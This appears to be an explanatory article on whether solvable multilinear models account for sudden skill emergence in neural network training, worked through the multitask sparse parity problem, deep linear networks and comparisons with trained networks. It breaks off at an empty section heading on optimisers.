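# Do simple multilinear models explain why abilities appear suddenly as training time, data and model size grow?

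## What is being explained, and on what test problem?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Most improvement during training is gradual, but some abilities appear suddenly. A network can do no better than guessing at a task for most of its training and then learn to solve it within a short period. Small networks of various sizes can also all fail at a task that a larger network of the same design does well. Researchers use the term "emergence" for the abrupt rise of a measured ability from near zero as training time, dataset size or parameter count grows.

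Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, proposed an explanation simple enough to work out by hand. Their model's output depends on products of parameters, and each ability follows an S-shaped curve over training time. To judge the explanation, we need a clear account of what it has to explain and a test problem where we can measure each ability separately.

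### Jumps in language models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from published tests, counting an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Two model families, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, scored close to zero on these problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes), and then their scores rose sharply, at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA. On MMLU, a set of 57 tests in subjects such as history, mathematics and law, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did far better. These models are now several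 generations old, but the sudden rise in their scores still needs explaining.

The threshold for a given task could differ between model families. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near chance, while a version of Google's later PaLM with 62 billion scored above chance. They suggest that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, though nobody had run the experiments to separate the two.

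It is also hard to tell from such cases which resource made the difference. There are three candidates:

- training time, $T$, the number of times that training updates the parameters;
- dataset size, $D$, the number of examples available for training;
- parameter count, $N$.

In most of the model families that Wei and colleagues studied, compute grew roughly in proportion to parameter count, so plots against either look much the same. The survey has no plots against dataset size because many families used the same number of training examples for every model size. Each point on its curves is a separate, finished model, so the curves don't show what happened during a training run. A network might fail because it has too few training steps, examples or parameters, so jumps along different axes may have different causes.

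It is also odd that individual abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are, averaged over examples. For language models, it falls so regularly with scale that researchers have traced its curve over more than seven orders of magnitude.

The two facts are compatible if different abilities jump at different moments. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on a mixture of 500 simple tasks. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the overall loss declined smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this contrast on 64 similar tasks and found that the drop in the weighted total loss was 22.6 times broader than the drop in the median task's loss.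 Something similar seems to happen in language models. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped text samples whose loss changed in similar ways during training, and found breakthroughs within the groups that were not visible in the overall loss curve.

Averaging explains why the total is smooth, but not why a single ability jumps. Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly right answers can hide gradual gains. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still has a subsection on whether such abilities really exist. A good test problem should therefore come with a measure that gives partial credit.

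### How training moves the parameters

The standard training method is gradient descent. For every parameter, it computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. It then moves each parameter a small distance downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla L$ (the gradient) for the list of slopes, and $\eta$, the learning rate, for a small number that sets the size of the step. For a model with a single parameter that should equal 5, the loss could be $\frac{1}{2}(5-\theta)^2$, which has slope $\theta - 5$. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 0.5, 0.95 and then 1.355, in steps that shrink as the error shrinks. For large datasets, programmers usually estimate the slope from a random batch of examples at each step, a variant called stochastic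 gradient descent.

Gradient flow is what remains when the steps become infinitely small. The sequence of separate moves turns into a continuous curve, which a differential equation describes:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

For the single parameter above, gradient flow gives $d\theta/dt = \eta(5-\theta)$. Gradient flow is useful because we can sometimes solve such an equation exactly and get a formula for the parameter at every moment of training. Real training takes finite steps and uses noisy slopes, so the formula still needs checking against simulation.

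Whether the equation has a neat solution depends on how the parameters enter the model. "Linear" can refer to either the parameters or the inputs. The function $\theta x_1 x_2$ is linear in its parameter, because doubling $\theta$ doubles the output, but it is not linear in its inputs, which it multiplies together. The function $a\,b\,x$ is linear in its input $x$, but doubling both parameters, $a$ and $b$, quadruples the output. It is linear in each parameter when the other is held fixed, so it is called multilinear in its parameters. As Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing for wider use of such models, a multilinear model need not be linear in its inputs. It can be built from fixed, nonlinear functions of the input, known as basis functions, with training adjusting only the weights on them. The model can then reproduce a very nonlinear target while its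 training equations stay tractable.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an even or an odd number of ones. In the sparse version, only a few of the bits count, and the learner gets examples with answers but isn't told which bits count.

The problem is hard because finding most of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance. Suppose the answer is the parity of three bits and a learner has found two of them. The parity of those two differs from the answer exactly when the third bit is one, which happens half the time. With 32 bits there are 4,960 possible triples, and only the parity of the correct triple correlates with the answer.

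Networks learn the task anyway. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on it, and almost all of them seemed to make no progress for a long time before their error fell rapidly. They also showed that gradient descent slowly strengthens the weights on the relevant bits well before the error changes, rather than searching blindly. Even a single sparse parity task is thus a small example of emergence in training time.

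Michaud and colleagues combined many such tasks into one dataset, which they called multitask sparse parity. Each input consists of control bits and what Nam and colleagues call skill bits. Exactly one control bit is a one, and its position gives the task's number. The skill bits are random, and each task has its own hidden subset of them that determines the answer.

In a small version of the problem with two tasks and eight skill bits, task 1 could depend on the skill bits in positions 2, 5 and 7, and task 2 on those in positions 1, 4 and 6. The correct output for each task is +5 if its three bits contain an even number of ones and −5 if they contain an odd number.

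| Control bits | Skill bits | Task | The three bits that count | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 10110010 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | +5 |
| 01 | 10110110 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | −5 |
| 01 | 10010010 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | +5 |
| 10 | 10110010 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −5 |

Flipping the sixth skill bit reverses the answer to task 2, but flipping the third does not change it. The last row has the same skill bits as the top row, but its control bits indicate task 1, and the answer is the opposite.

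In their main experiments, Nam and colleagues used five tasks and 32 skill bits, with three hidden bits per task and no bit shared between tasks. The tasks do not turn up equally often. Task $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall off. For $n_s$ tasks the exact probability is

$$P(k) = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n_s} j^{-(\alpha+1)}}$$

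For $\alpha = 0.6$ and five tasks, the task frequencies are 0.593, 0.196, 0.102, 0.064 and 0.045. In a batch of 4,000 examples, about 2,370 belong to task 1 and 180 to task 5. The power law comes from Michaud and colleagues, who conjecture that the skills needed to predict natural text have frequencies of this form.

The test problem leaves out many of the complications of language. Every task depends on three bits, so all are equally difficult, and no task builds on another. The tasks therefore differ systematically only in how often they occur. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it also makes success on this problem weak evidence about abilities that differ in difficulty or depend on one another.

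### Skills and their strength

Nam and colleagues call each task a skill and write it as a function. The skill function $g_k$ takes the whole input, control bits included. If the control bits name task $k$, its value is +1 when the three hidden bits contain an even number of ones and −1 when they contain an odd number. If the control bits name any other task, its value is 0. The function that the network must reproduce is then

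$$f^*(x) = S\,\big(g_1(x) + g_2(x) + \dots + g_{n_s}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the whole input. The target scale $S$ is the size of the correct answer, 5 in the miniature above and in the main experiments. On any given input only one term of the sum differs from zero, so the skills never overlap.

The skill strength $R_k$ measures how far a network has acquired skill $k$. It is the average of the network's output $f$ multiplied by $g_k$, taken over inputs that belong to task $k$:

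$$R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\,g_k(x)\,f(x)\;\big|\;\text{task } k\,\big]$$

Nam and colleagues estimate the strength $R_k$ of each skill from 20,000 random inputs. The strength is 0 for a network that always outputs 0, for one that always outputs +5, even though it is right half the time, and for one that computes the parity of only two of the three bits. A network whose output always has the correct sign but a size of only 2 has $R_k = 2$, or $R_k/S = 0.4$. The skill counts as fully learned at $R_k/S = 1$. The measure changes continuously with the output, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot cause it to jump.

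Skill strength and loss are closely related but not identical. The loss in these experiments is half the squared difference between the network's output and the target, averaged over inputs. A network that outputs $5g_k + 1$ on task $k$ has full skill strength, because the added constant has no correlation with parity, but its loss on the task is 0.5. In the solvable model, full skill strength always means zero loss, because the loss on a skill is exactly $\frac{1}{2}(S-R_k)^2$.

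The total loss is the sum of the losses on the separate skills, each weighted by the skill's frequency. With $S = 5$, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has a total loss of 12.5. Learning only skill 1 reduces this loss to about 5.1, whereas learning only skill 5 reduces it by less than 0.6. A network can therefore fully learn a rare skill with little change in its total loss.

On this problem, researchers can vary one resource while the other two are plentiful, which they could not do with the language models in the 2022 survey. Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network, which has one hidden layer of simple nonlinear units between input and output, and defined $N$ as the number of those units rather than the number of weights. To approximate unlimited resources, they used 1,000 hidden units for parameters, new random examples in every batch for data, and 500,000 steps for training time.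 Whichever resource they varied, a skill's strength stayed near zero and then rose abruptly, usually earlier for more frequent skills, though the results scattered more widely in the runs that varied $N$.

A simple model of these curves should explain why a skill's strength stays near zero and then rises suddenly instead of climbing steadily. It should also explain what determines the number of steps, examples or hidden units at which each skill rises. The remaining question is whether real networks, which begin with no skill functions and have to form them during training, acquire skills suddenly for the same reason as the model or only produce similar curves.

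## Why does a product of parameters learn in a sudden step?

The solvable model of Nam and colleagues skips the hardest part of the parity problem. Its skill functions are built in, so it never has to find out which bits count. It only has to learn how strongly to use each function, and it stores that strength as a product of two parameters:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_k\,b_k\,g_k(x)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ most frequent skills. The strength $R_k$ of skill $k$ is $a_k b_k$, and training is complete when every product equals the target scale $S$. A model with a single weight per skill could represent the same functions, but the second parameter changes how the model trains.

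### Two factors that speed each other up

The loss on skill $k$ is now $\frac{1}{2}(S - a_k b_k)^2$, which counts towards the total in proportion to the skill's frequency $p_k$. No other skill's loss involves $a_k$ or $b_k$, so each skill trains as if the others did not exist. Under gradient flow, the two parameters of one skill obey

$$\frac{da_k}{dT} = \eta\,p_k\,b_k\,(S - a_k b_k), \qquad \frac{db_k}{dT} = \eta\,p_k\,a_k\,(S - a_k b_k)$$

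The parameters $a_k$ and $b_k$ each change at a rate proportional to the other. If $b_k$ is tiny, a change in $a_k$ hardly affects the output, so the slope of the loss with respect to $a_k$ is tiny too. When both start small, both move slowly, but any growth in one speeds up the other. Nam and colleagues call this the dynamical feedback principle in a 2025 position paper.

To get an equation for the strength itself, we apply the product rule to $R_k = a_k b_k$, which gives $dR_k/dT = \eta\,p_k\,(a_k^2 + b_k^2)(S - R_k)$. If the two parameters start out equal and positive, they stay equal, because their equations are then identical. Both squares equal $R_k$, and the equation becomes

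$$\frac{dR_k}{dT} = 2\,\eta\,p_k\,R_k\,(S - R_k)$$

The growth is slow at the start, when $R_k$ is small, and slow at the end, when $S - R_k$ is small. It is fastest halfway. The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow the ratio of what the model has learned to what remains, $R_k/(S - R_k)$. That ratio grows exponentially, at the constant rate $2\eta p_k S$, for the whole of training. Rearranging for $R_k$ gives the S-shaped curve:

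$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k S T}}$$

The most frequent skill in the five-task problem makes up 59.3% of the inputs. In this example, its target strength is $S = 5$, and the learning rate is 0.01, chosen for illustration. Both parameters start at 0.0224, so the skill's strength, which is their product, starts at 0.0005, a ten-thousandth of the target. The strength grows by about 6% per step at first. After 50 steps it has grown almost twentyfold, but the curve still looks flat on an ordinary plot because the strength started so small and is only 0.2% of the target. It reaches 5% of the target at step 106 and 95% at step 205. At half the target, it rises 2,500 times as fast as at the start.

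### The same skills with one weight each

The linear model has the same skill functions, data and loss, but replaces the product $a_k b_k$ with a single weight $\theta_k$. Its equation is $d\theta_k/dT = \eta\,p_k\,(S - \theta_k)$. No second factor holds back the growth, so a weight that starts at zero moves fastest at the very first step and then slows down:

$$\theta_k(T) = S\left(1 - e^{-\eta p_k T}\right)$$

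The formulas give these times, in training steps, for the five skills with $\alpha = 0.6$, $S = 5$, a learning rate of 0.01 and, for the product, a starting strength of $S/10^4$:

| Skill | Product reaches 5% | Product reaches 95% | Single weight reaches 5% | Single weight reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 205 | 9 | 505 |
| 2 | 320 | 622 | 26 | 1,532 |
| 3 | 613 | 1,189 | 50 | 2,931 |
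| 4 | 972 | 1,885 | 80 | 4,645 |
| 5 | 1,388 | 2,693 | 114 | 6,638 |

Both models learn frequent skills first, so the order of learning doesn't depend on the product. With a single weight, the climb from 5% to 95% takes 57 times as long as reaching the first 5%, and the curve never looks flat before it rises. With a product, the climb takes slightly less time than the wait before it. Since the models differ in nothing else, the multiplication must cause this wait. The product model finishes earlier in the table only because of the target scale. With $S = 1$, the linear model would finish first.

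Training time enters both formulas only as $p_k T$, so every skill follows the same curve, stretched in proportion to its rarity. Skill 5 is 13 times rarer than skill 1 and takes 13 times as long both to appear and to finish. A skill's emergent time is when its strength first reaches a small set fraction of its final value, such as 5%, and this time grows as $k^{\alpha+1}$. The rarest skill's rise is 13 times slower than the most common skill's, but seems just as sharp on the logarithmic time axis that researchers often use to plot such results. Each skill's rise is "sudden" only in the sense that it is short compared with the wait before it.

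### Deep linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived the S-shaped curve before the parity model was introduced. It studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with no nonlinear activation between them. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by a matrix $W_2$. The single matrix $W_2W_1$ would give the same output, so here too the extra layer affects only how training proceeds.

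These networks are harder to solve because changing one entry of $W_1$ affects many outputs, through many entries of $W_2$. Saxe and colleagues decoupled the weights by changing coordinates, starting from the input-output correlation matrix, which contains the average product of each output with each input.

Suppose a network must learn $y_1 = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 + 3x_2$. The sum of the outputs is 4 times the sum of the inputs, and the difference between the outputs is 2 times the difference between the inputs. The task therefore splits into two independent parts, with strengths 4 and 2. The singular value decomposition finds such a split for any matrix. The strengths are called singular values, and each pairing of an input pattern with an output pattern is called a mode. In these coordinates, a two-layer network behaves like a set of separate products, one per mode. Each product follows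 the S-shaped curve, with its singular value $s$ as the target and a rate of $2\eta s$.

In the example, the network learns the sum in a little over half the time it takes to learn the difference. Between those two times, both outputs are $2(x_1 + x_2)$.

The exact solution needs assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. If $x_1$ varied much more than $x_2$, the sum and the difference would be correlated, and learning one would disturb the other. This condition is stricter than necessary, and *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the same patterns split up both the correlations among the inputs and those between inputs and outputs. Our example would still separate if $x_1$ and $x_2$ tended to rise together, as long as they varied equally. If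 even the weaker condition fails, part of the derivation still holds, but the equations no longer separate as cleanly.

The starting weights must also be small and aligned, meaning that each mode has its own chain of weights through the layers and no weights connect, say, the sum of the inputs to the difference of the outputs. Random starting weights are not aligned, but when Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks from small random weights, the curves stayed close to the formula. This is probably because weights tend to line up with the modes during training, as Jarvis and colleagues point out. They regard assuming alignment as nearly the same as assuming that the network is learning features, so the assumption is reasonable for small starting weights and unsafe for large ones.

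The parity model satisfies these conditions by construction, because its skill functions never overlap and each has its own pair of parameters from the beginning. Its skills all have the same target $S$ but differ in frequency, whereas the modes of a linear network with whitened inputs differ in the size of their targets. Both models learn their skills or modes in order of correlation with the correct output, which for skill $k$ is $p_k S$.

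A deep linear network could not replace the parity model, though. The parity of three random bits is uncorrelated with any single bit, so the input-output correlation matrix for the raw bits is all zeros, and the network would have no modes to learn. Nam and colleagues avoid this problem by supplying the skill functions. The mathematics of Saxe and colleagues explains how the strength of a known function grows, but not how a network finds the function.

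### Starting weights and depth

How sudden is the step? In the two-factor model, the climb from 5% to 95% always lasts $2\ln 19 \approx 5.9$ units of time, where one unit is $1/(2\eta p_k S)$ training steps. The wait before it lasts

$$\ln\left(\frac{S/R_k(0) - 1}{19}\right)$$

of the same units. With $S/R_k(0) = 10^4$, as in the table, the wait is 6.3 units and the climb takes 0.94 times as long. That is an S-shaped curve, but hardly a jump. With $S/R_k(0) = 10^8$, the wait is 15.5 units and the climb takes only 0.38 times as long. To get there, both starting parameters have to be a hundred times smaller. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting strength, so a product of two factors gives a rather modest step unless the starting weights are extremely small.

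More layers have a much stronger effect. Consider a mode whose strength $u$ is the product of $L$ equal weights, one per layer. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the product of the other $L - 1$, which gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for deeper networks (with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time):

$$\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{2 - 2/L}\,(s - u)$$

For $L = 1$ this is the linear model, and for $L = 2$ it is the equation we have already solved. With three layers, the growth rate at small $u$ is proportional to $u^{4/3}$ instead of $u$, so the percentage growth rate also starts low and increases with $u$.

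Let $s = 1$ and let $u$ start at one millionth. The mode reaches half its final strength after 6.9 time units with two layers, 99 with three, and about 500 with four. The climb from 5% to 95% takes about 2.9 units with either two or three layers. That is 0.54 of the time needed to reach 5% with two layers but only 0.03 with three, so a three-layer product does learn in a clear jump.

The starting weights also matter more in deeper networks. Halving every starting weight lengthens the wait from 6.9 to 7.6 units in the two-layer case, but doubles it in the three-layer case. This kind of suddenness depends on both the task and the settings a programmer chooses before training.

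### When skills arrive one at a time

Training is stage-like if one skill is almost fully learned before the next begins to rise. Nam and colleagues make this precise with a small cut-off $\epsilon$. The time that skill $k$ takes to climb from a fraction $\epsilon$ of its target to $1 - \epsilon$ must be shorter than the gap between its emergent time and that of skill $k+1$. Putting the S-shaped curve into this condition gives

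$$\ln\left(\frac{S/R(0) - 1}{1/\epsilon - 1}\right) > \frac{2\ln(1/\epsilon - 1)}{\left(\frac{k+1}{k}\right)^{\alpha+1} - 1}$$

where $R(0)$ is the starting strength, the same for all skills. The learning rate has cancelled out. What remains is the ratio between the frequencies of neighbouring skills, $\left(\frac{k+1}{k}\right)^{\alpha+1}$, and that ratio gets closer to 1 for rarer skills. Skill 1 is three times as frequent as skill 2 when $\alpha = 0.6$, but skill 4 is only 1.4 times as frequent as skill 5.

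With a cut-off of 5%, these are the smallest values of $S/R(0)$ that keep neighbouring skills apart, along with the largest starting value of each parameter that achieves it when $S = 5$:

| Skills to separate | Smallest $S/R(0)$ | Largest starting parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 346 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 12,000 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 4 | 450,000 | 0.003 |
| 4 and 5 | 17 million | 0.0005 |

In the earlier example, where the ratio was $10^4$, skill 1 was finished well before skill 2 appeared. Skill 3 appeared just before skill 2 was finished, and skill 5 appeared about 500 steps before skill 4 was finished. A ratio of $10^8$ would separate all five skills, but a sixth would overlap with the fifth. Each additional skill raises the required ratio by a factor of roughly 40, so for a task with hundreds of skills, no realistic choice of starting weights would separate them all.

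Overlap does no harm inside the model, because its skills never interact, but it matters when we apply the model to a real network, where all the skills share the same weights. Nam and colleagues speculate that a real network behaves as if its skills were independent because it learns them in stages. If they are right, the model should work best for the few most frequent skills and be less reliable for rare ones.

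### When the step disappears

So far the two parameters of each skill have started out equal and small. The step depends on both conditions. From the equations for $a_k$ and $b_k$ it follows that $a_k^2 - b_k^2$ never changes during training, so any imbalance at the start is permanent. Writing $C$ for this constant, we get the general equation

$$\frac{dR_k}{dT} = \eta\,p_k\,\sqrt{C^2 + 4R_k^2}\;(S - R_k)$$

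When $C = 0$, this is the equation for the S-shaped curve. When $C$ is much larger than $2S$, the square root hardly changes during training, so the equation is approximately the linear model's with a different speed. Suppose $S = 5$, $a_k$ starts at 10 and $b_k$ starts at 0. By the end of training, $b_k$ has risen to 0.5, while $a_k$ has moved only from 10 to 10.01. Only $b_k$ has really trained, so there was no feedback, and the strength rose fastest at the first step. Even a much milder imbalance removes the wait. If $a_k$ starts at 1 and $b_k$ at 0, the strength starts rising exactly as fast as in the linear model, and by the halfway point it is rising about 2.5 times as fast as it did at the start.

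Equal parameters also produce no step if their product starts close to the target, because the model then begins on the upper half of the S-shaped curve. A wide network can learn without a step even if its output starts at zero. Nam and colleagues show this with a toy network whose output is proportional to the sum of many products, in which every weight starts at +1 or −1. If half the products start at +1 and half at −1, they cancel. With 10,000 products, a sum divided by 100 (the square root of their number) and a target of 5, each weight has to change by only about 2.5%. The weights that set the speed of learning therefore stay nearly constant, and the output approaches its target along the linear model's curve.

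In the lazy regime, the weights stay close to where they started and the network trains much as a linear model would. The rich regime, by contrast, is one in which the weights change a lot and feed back on one another. Nam and colleagues produced lazy training in simulations of linear networks either by making the layers unequal or by making the starting weights large relative to the target.

This explanation can be tested by changing the starting weights. If a product of small weights causes the abrupt rise, the same network should learn the same skill gradually when its starting weights are larger or less balanced. An explanation based only on task difficulty would not predict that.

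### Noise from random batches

Gradient flow leaves out the noise that random batches add to stochastic gradient descent. This noise might in principle move a network off its plateau early or change the order in which it learns.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied this in networks with small starting weights. They described training by an equation with a random term whose size depends on the current weights. For balanced and aligned weights, whitened inputs and training data without errors, the variance of the noise along a mode of strength $w$ and target $s$ is

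$$D(w) = 2\,\frac{\eta}{b}\,L^2\,(s - w)^2\,w^{4(L-1)/L}$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $L$ the number of layers. This is $2\eta/b$ times the square of the speed at which the mode would grow without noise. The jolts are therefore tiny on the plateau, where the mode barely moves, and they fade away once the mode is learned. In a two-layer network they peak when the mode is half learned, and in a four-layer network at 60%. Noise of this kind is at its weakest just where it would have to be strong to end the wait early.

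The simulations agree with this account. In a six-layer linear network with five modes, Corlouer and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent still learned the modes in stages and in the same order as ordinary gradient descent, but took longer to learn each one. The noise they measured in a four-layer network also peaked close to the predicted times, even though the weights were not perfectly balanced or aligned. If the training answers contain random errors, a mode keeps fluctuating around its target at the end of training instead of settling on it.

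The continuous equation predicts the timing less accurately. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation took about 30. These experiments used batches of a single example by default, the noisiest possible setting.

Batch noise should matter much less in the parity model. Every example of a given skill has the same loss and gives the same slope, so the only randomness is how many examples of each skill a batch contains. A batch of 4,000 contains about 180 examples of skill 5, give or take 13, which makes the slope for that skill uncertain by about 7% at each step. These errors largely cancel over the 1,388 steps before skill 5 emerges, and shift its emergent time by about 0.2%.

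## Does the model predict when skills appear during training?

Nam and colleagues tested the S-shaped curve against a real network, which has no built-in skill functions and must learn from examples which bits matter.

The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Nam and colleagues trained it on the five-task problem with 32 skill bits, $\alpha = 0.6$ and $S = 5$, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05. They trained for 30,000 steps with 4,000 new examples per step, measured the strength of all five skills every 50 steps, and repeated the run at least ten times.

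Nam and colleagues give the standard deviation of the random starting weights as 0.001 in their text but 0.01 in their table of settings. In the solvable model, making both parameters of a skill ten times smaller would delay its halfway point by 50% if $S/R(0)$ was $10^4$ before the change. This would delay all five skills by the same proportion, so their relative timing would not change, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which value is right.

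### Slowing the model's clock

Left as it is, the model learns far too fast, because the network must first build each skill function out of hidden units. Nam and colleagues account for the extra work with a constant $\mathcal{B}$, between 0 and 1, which multiplies every skill function. They call the result the extended model, and its curve for skill $k$ is

$$\frac{R_k(T)}{S} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{S}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k \mathcal{B}^2 S T}}$$

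This is the earlier curve with time running slower by a factor of $\mathcal{B}^2$. (If $\mathcal{B}$ multiplies the skill functions in the model but not those in the target, the algebra gives a factor of $\mathcal{B}$, not $\mathcal{B}^2$. The slip does no harm, because Nam and colleagues chose the factor to fit a measured curve.)

They found the constant by training a separate network on a single parity task ($p_1 = 1$) and fitting the model to its learning curve. The best fit was $\mathcal{B}^2 = 1/22$, meaning the network learned 22 times more slowly than a model with the skill built in. They then used this value for all five skills in the larger problem and fitted nothing else.

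For a worked example, suppose that $S/R(0)$ is $10^4$, an illustrative value. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $S = 5$, the exponent grows by $p_k/44$ per step, and the extended model gives these times, rounded to the nearest ten steps:

| Skill | Frequency | Reaches 5% | Reaches half | Reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 470 | 680 | 900 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 1,410 | 2,070 | 2,740 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 2,700 | 3,970 | 5,230 |
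| 4 | 0.064 | 4,270 | 6,280 | 8,290 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 6,110 | 8,980 | 11,850 |

Without the slowdown, skill 1 would reach half its target at about step 31.

The slowdown of 22 depends on the assumed starting strength as well as on the network. With $S/R(0) = 10^8$, a slowdown of 11 would put every halfway point at the same step as in the table, but the climb from 5% to 95% would take half as long.

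### What the agreement is evidence for

In the experiment, the network learned the five skills in the predicted order and at close to the predicted times. Nam and colleagues plot the predicted curves over the measured ones, with a band showing one standard deviation across runs.

The absolute delay is no evidence for the model, because the calibration set it. Even a model that is completely wrong about how networks find the relevant bits could match the single-skill curve's halfway point with its time axis stretched by the right amount.

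The spacing between skills is a real prediction. If the network took the same number of steps to find the relevant bits for every skill, and only the growth afterwards depended on frequency, a constant fitted to one skill would put the rare skills much too late. The match means rarity slows the search for a skill's relevant bits about as much as it slows the growth of the skill's strength.

We should expect this spacing because plain gradient descent weights everything it learns about a skill by that skill's frequency. If the skills don't interfere with one another, learning skill $k$ depends on time only through $p_k T$, whatever the learning process is. A linear model has this property too, as the previous section showed. So the spacing supports the claim that the skills develop independently, but evidence for a product of parameters has to come from the shape of each curve, which is flat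 at first and then steep. Nam and colleagues conclude that finding a skill function in a two-layer network resembles learning a product in their model. The shape of the curves makes that plausible, but it doesn't show what the hidden units do while the curve is flat.

One constant can serve for all five skills because all five tasks are equally hard. A task with four hidden bits instead of three would presumably need a larger slowdown, and the model has no way of calculating it. Minniti and colleagues write the general case as

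$$T_q \propto \frac{\kappa_q}{p_q}$$

where $T_q$ is the time needed to learn a skill $q$, $p_q$ is the share of examples that require it, and $\kappa_q$, which they call conditional complexity, is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. In these terms, the five-skill experiment varied $p_q$ and held $\kappa_q$ fixed.

### The same test with a transformer

Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on five parity tasks. It had one block with four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. This time they used a steeper power law, with $\alpha = 0.9$, a target scale of 1, and gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

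A skill's emergent time is the step at which it reaches 5% of its target. Over five runs, the emergent time of skill $k$ grew as $k^{\alpha+1}$, or $k^{1.9}$ here, as the solvable model predicts. Skill 2 should therefore appear 3.7 times as late as skill 1, and skill 5 about 21 times as late. The individual curves were also S-shaped on an ordinary time axis.

This is evidence that the spacing doesn't depend on the two-layer design. But it is a weaker test than the first, because a power law in emergent times doesn't show how quickly each skill improves afterwards, and it too would follow from any process in which the skills develop independently. Five skills are also rather few for establishing a power law. Nam and colleagues left a closer study of other architectures to later work.

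### Why the network finishes late

The extended model differs most clearly from the two-layer network at the end of each learning curve. The network starts to learn a skill at about the predicted time but takes longer than predicted to finish. Changing $\mathcal{B}^2$ cannot fix this, because it stretches the time before learning starts and the time learning takes by the same factor.

Nam and colleagues explain the long tail with a network small enough to write out. The task is the parity of three bits, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with all eight possible inputs in the training set. The network has three hidden neurons. It would normally have 16 adjustable numbers, but Nam and colleagues tied most of them together, leaving four: $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ and a constant $c$. If we define $z = x_2 - x_1 - x_3$ and write $\sigma$ for the ReLU function, the output is

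$$f(x) = -2w_1^2\,\sigma(z) + w_2^2\,\sigma(z+1) + w_3^2\,\sigma(-z-1) + c$$

The quantity $z$ can be 1, 0, −1 or −2. The number of ones in the input is odd when $z$ is 1 or −1 and even when $z$ is 0 or −2. The correct output therefore zigzags as $z$ changes, and the neurons produce the bends. The network computes parity exactly when all three squares equal $2S$ and $c$ equals $-S$.

Each weight appears squared because it occurs once on the way into a neuron and once on the way out. Each neuron's contribution is therefore a product of two equal factors, much like $a_k b_k$ in the solvable model, and follows a nearly S-shaped curve. The neurons grow at different speeds, though. The first and third each respond to only one of the eight inputs (010 and 101, respectively), but the third neuron's output weight is half as large as the first's, so the third neuron starts growing at half the rate.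 The second also starts slowly, because it pushes the output up on 010, where the correct answer is $-S$. It speeds up once the first neuron has corrected the output there.

In the simulation, the first two neurons finished at around the same time, and the third took about twice as long. The network's skill strength is the sum of the three neurons' contributions. The first neuron eventually supplies half and the others a quarter each. If the third neuron never grew, the best fit would have a skill strength of only 5/8 of the target. The total therefore rises quickly at first, then more slowly as the last neuron grows. Nam and colleagues found that it had a longer tail than a single S-shaped curve with $\mathcal{B}^2 = 1/3$. The slowdown is much milder than 1/22, presumably because the tied weights already contain the right pattern and the network doesn't have to find the relevant bits.

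A network with 1,000 hidden units can spread a skill over many neurons that learn at different speeds, so the same thing should happen on a larger scale. The three-neuron example shows that this mechanism is enough to produce a tail, but Nam and colleagues do not separate the contributions of individual neurons in the large network.

The tail also bears on their suggestion that a real network's skills stay independent because it learns them in stages. Skills 2 and 3 already overlap slightly in the worked example above, and if the network finishes each skill later than the model does, successive skills overlap even more. So either a moderate overlap does little harm, or something other than separate stages keeps the skills independent.

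### A different optimiser changes the timing

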